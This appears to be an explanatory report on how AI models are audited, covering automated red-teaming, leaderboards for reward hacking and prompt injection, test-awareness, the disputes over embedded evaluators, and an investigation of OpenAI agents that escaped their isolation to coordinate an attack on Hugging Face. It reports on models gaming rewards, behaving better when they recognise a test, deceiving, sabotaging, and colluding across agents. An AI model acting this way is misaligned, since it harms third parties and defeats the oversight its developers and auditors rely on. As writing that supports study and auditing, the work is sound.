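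*CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for hidden behaviour without access to the model's internals. It trains a second language model to write prompts, rewarding it when the target model gives a harmful answer. The prompt-writer could find one trick and repeat it, so CALM also rewards curiosity, which in this kind of training usually means trying something unfamiliar. It found prompts that led models to complete sentences about celebrities with insults.

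A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't measure how often customers will encounter it, because the program looks for unusual prompts. An unsuccessful search is even harder to interpret, because the program may have looked in the wrong places. An auditor can't use it to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, as they could after 30,000 random queries without a failure.

To compare models, companies and regulators need the same tests for all of them. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, on 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 tests. One measures reward hacking, and another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. The table combines figures from iAfrica and Fakti's *Some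 AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Test | Lowest failure rates | Some of the highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Google has models at both ends of the table, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of how the company's models will do on another. The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may not be. The reward hacking test has only 25 scenarios, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could come from how the models handled one or two of them.

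The prompt injection success rates depend on how many attacks are allowed. Gray Swan allowed up to 15. If each had an equal and independent chance of success, allowing 150 would raise Gemini 4 Argon's rate from 2.3% to about 21%. Real attacks are not independent, so the increase might be smaller, but a determined attacker could still succeed much more often than the table shows.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes, but it has business ties to companies whose models it rates. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's products, and Gray Swan developed 12 tests with Nvidia. The results show no sign of favouritism towards Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did worst on prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for reward hacking, and their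 ties to Gray Swan are a reason to treat that result with caution. Other researchers could repeat the tests to settle whether these ties affected the results.

### When a model recognises the test

All these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with customers, which it may not do. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026, could often tell when they were being tested, and a model that can tell may behave better during the test.

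Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only one test out of 10,000. An auditor who runs 3,000 tests has a 26% chance of catching it, compared with 95% if the model couldn't recognise tests. If the model recognises every test, running more of them won't help.

Automated audits are often easy to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared conversations from Petri with real ones. It measured how often a Petri conversation was judged more realistic than a real one, so 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. For audits of reward hacking in programming tasks, the average was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when Petri had system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real use.

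The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests the models weren't behaving better just because the original tests looked artificial. But the improved audits were still fairly easy to tell from real use, so a model hiding something could have recognised both versions. The score also measures how easily the conversations can be told from real use, not how often the audited model noticed.

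An auditor can also miss bad behaviour by testing the wrong kind of task, even if the model doesn't recognise the test. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive and sabotage more widely. After further training to correct this, it behaved well in conversation but not when programming, so an auditor who only chatted with it would have found nothing wrong.

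Realistic tests of programming work require material that outsiders usually don't have. Kissane and colleagues could improve Petri's audits because they had system prompts and code from real use. An auditor with only an API account has to invent them, so the model is more likely to detect that the task isn't real.

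## Who may audit, with what access, and who controls publication

A developer can give an auditor the system prompts, code and records that outsiders lack. In return, it usually approves the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and removes confidential material from the report. Someone who buys API access needs no approval and can publish freely, but can learn only by querying the model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and within weeks they were negotiating with evaluators over who would control the reports.

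### Auditing without an invitation

Even auditors who pay for access need some permission from the provider, because they must accept its terms of service and it can close their accounts if it thinks they have broken them. Safety tests often look like misuse, since an auditor can only test whether a model will explain how to make a weapon by asking it to.

In March 2024 more than 200 researchers complained in an open letter that companies applied their rules against misuse so broadly that auditors feared bans or legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. OpenAI was then accusing *The New York Times* of "hacking" by probing ChatGPT for copyright problems.

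The letter accompanied a paper by Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors, which the Knight Institute summarises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). Somebody still has to decide who is acting in good faith, since a person seeking weapon instructions can also claim to be a researcher. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a later paper by 34 authors, called for similar protections and a coordinated system for reporting flaws, according to the Knight Institute's announcement.

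A provider can also cut off a customer over a commercial dispute. In August 2025 Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for evaluation and safety work (Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*), though nothing suggests that it had to. The two companies had recently tested each other's models with some safety filters relaxed, and both said the dispute was unrelated to those tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

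A safe harbour wouldn't help an outsider test a model that the developer hasn't released. This became important in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so no customer could have tested it before the attack.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

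METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had already worked with OpenAI in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had API access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and to the model's raw reasoning. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication.

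The investigation in August gave outsiders much more to work with. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

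| Resource | What the three investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
| The agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board |
| Records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, including raw reasoning |
| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | API access without cybersecurity filters, for analysing the data |
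| The main model behind the attack | No access |
| OpenAI's servers | No direct access, but they could request more data |

The auditors took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute and had raised the limit to 400 million by the last visit. Few uninvited auditors could afford this much API use.

The extra visits changed the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196, found with a simpler search for agents that used the message board. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. They might well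 have published the mistake if they had stopped after two days.

To check for missing records, the auditors also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other invited auditors could use this method, though here both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

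Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites these problems as a reason to regard the study as incomplete. They are a real weakness, but they came from the volume of data and the short time available, not from OpenAI's edits. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

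### What OpenAI removed from the report

Before the investigation began, OpenAI agreed that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed the team to quote only 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning in the public report, so the report paraphrases others. The private report to OpenAI included more than 100. OpenAI also removed some figures and some of the background on how it had trained and used the main model. The team made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

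Wijk and colleagues stood by their findings. They state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked a redaction, but readers cannot verify this.

The investigators write in a footnote that they knew a report like theirs could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. This is more worrying than the redactions, which the report marks, because readers can't see where the investigators chose milder wording.

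The agreed scope probably limited the report more than the redactions did. The team answered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were adequate. One of the seven questions, requested by OpenAI, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The team found that it had, because many tasks were impossible, which drove the agents to look for ways to cheat.

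### The promises of September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access", and the company said they should have "editorial independence".

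On 22 September, OpenAI added conditions by publishing four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) notes that one of the principles gives developers time to fix problems before publication. Like the customary 90-day wait in security research, this delays the publication of a finding but does not change its content.

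At the end of the month, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Independent evaluation is one of the four safety measures in the one-page accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and doesn't specify who should carry out the evaluations, what evaluators may see or what they may publish.

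Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a separate letter arguing that voluntary commitments weren't enough. According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), the signatories wanted a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish serious incidents.

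### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, Reuters reported on the private negotiations in an article that The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person.

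The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding anyone embedded at one company to work at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. Approval amounts to a veto, so the reply partly confirms what Reuters had reported. The policy for new evaluators also falls short of what Amodei had called for a month earlier. Anthropic had named Faculty,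 an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

OpenAI said it would remove confidential information from reports but wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

A right to redact is narrower than a veto, since the developer can't suppress a conclusion just because it is embarrassing. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. In the August report, for example, OpenAI removed background on how it had trained the main model, which readers would want when working out whether other models might behave the same way.

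### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are research organisations that study AI safety, and Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internal activity. The four work under considerably different terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
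| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Covers one training run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
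| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Not announced | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes.)

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints, source code and training data. This is far more than any API customer gets, but Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

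Transluce's other terms are unusually detailed. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any further access it requests, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found another such model misbehaving, the committee would know but the public wouldn't. Transluce's terms are stricter in this respect than those of Wijk and colleagues, who were able to publish dozens of pages about an internal-only model in August.

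Critics objected to several of the other terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

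OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, reportedly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Fair or not, the dismissals give remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

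In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined third-party assessments as work that confirms or adds evidence to claims about safety. Apollo's assignment fits this definition, since Apollo will test four claims, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. This is useful, but an assessor who starts from a list of claims may miss a problem that isn't on it.

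In October, METR proposed a wide survey of misbehaviour by a developer's agents, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than this proposal, though METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

### Analysis without handing over the weights

Developers object that an auditor who receives a model's weights could leak them or let them be stolen. Structured access is meant to meet this objection by keeping the weights on the developer's own machines, where the auditor runs approved kinds of analysis. Casper and colleagues recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards to protect the weights during such audits.

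The auditor can work remotely or on site. To check whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics, for example, a remote auditor could send 1,000 prompts through a special API and get back one layer's activations for one token of each prompt. With a hidden dimension of 12,288, like GPT-3's, and 16 bits per number, that is about 25 kilobytes per prompt, or 25 megabytes in total. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, would take up a terabyte, which is 40,000 times as much. A developer that limits and records what leaves its machines can therefore allow this experiment with little risk of leaking the weights.

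Letting auditors see activations carries some risk, because activations can reveal weights. An auditor who sees both the final vector h and the logits z = Wh for enough prompts can solve for the weight matrix W exactly. Carlini and colleagues couldn't do this because they had only the model's outputs. The same calculation works for any other matrix multiplication in the model if the auditor sees its inputs and outputs. A developer could reasonably restrict which layers an auditor may examine and how often.

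The developer could also run the auditor's code and return only the result, such as how accurately a classifier guessed users' politics. This reveals the least, but the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model. Remote attestation, a hardware check that can show customers which weights produced their answers, could provide some assurance.

On-site work solves the problem of stolen weights more simply, because Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. But the October negotiations were mainly about what evaluators might remember and tell a competitor, which restrictions on computers cannot prevent. OpenAI's answer includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Few organisations can do this work, so a rule against working for two developers at once would leave each developer with fewer to choose from.

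The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, says its members aim, where appropriate, for outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose". The dispute is over who decides what is appropriate. Security is a legitimate reason for developers to control how an auditor handles weights and code, but a weak reason for them to choose which employees the auditor may interview.

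### Access that a developer cannot refuse

The EU can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission may demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It has had these powers since August 2026 and can fine a provider that refuses access.

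Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Act was adequate to deal with the risks of uncontrolled AI systems. The AI Office's formal requests in August were only for information, a milder step than an evaluation.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued for the FRONTIER Act, a US bill under which outside experts would judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. The bill's supporters expect it to create a market for independent verification, like the markets for inspectors and auditors in other industries. Evaluators in such a market might depend less on any one developer's goodwill, provided developers don't choose and pay their own evaluators.

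Courts can also compel disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, without an approved list. But the evidence may stay sealed for years, and the lawyers will look for what helps prove a violation, which may not be what other developers or the public most need to know.

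Article 92 of the EU AI Act has a similar limit. It gives access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, but independent researchers can't use it to request access.
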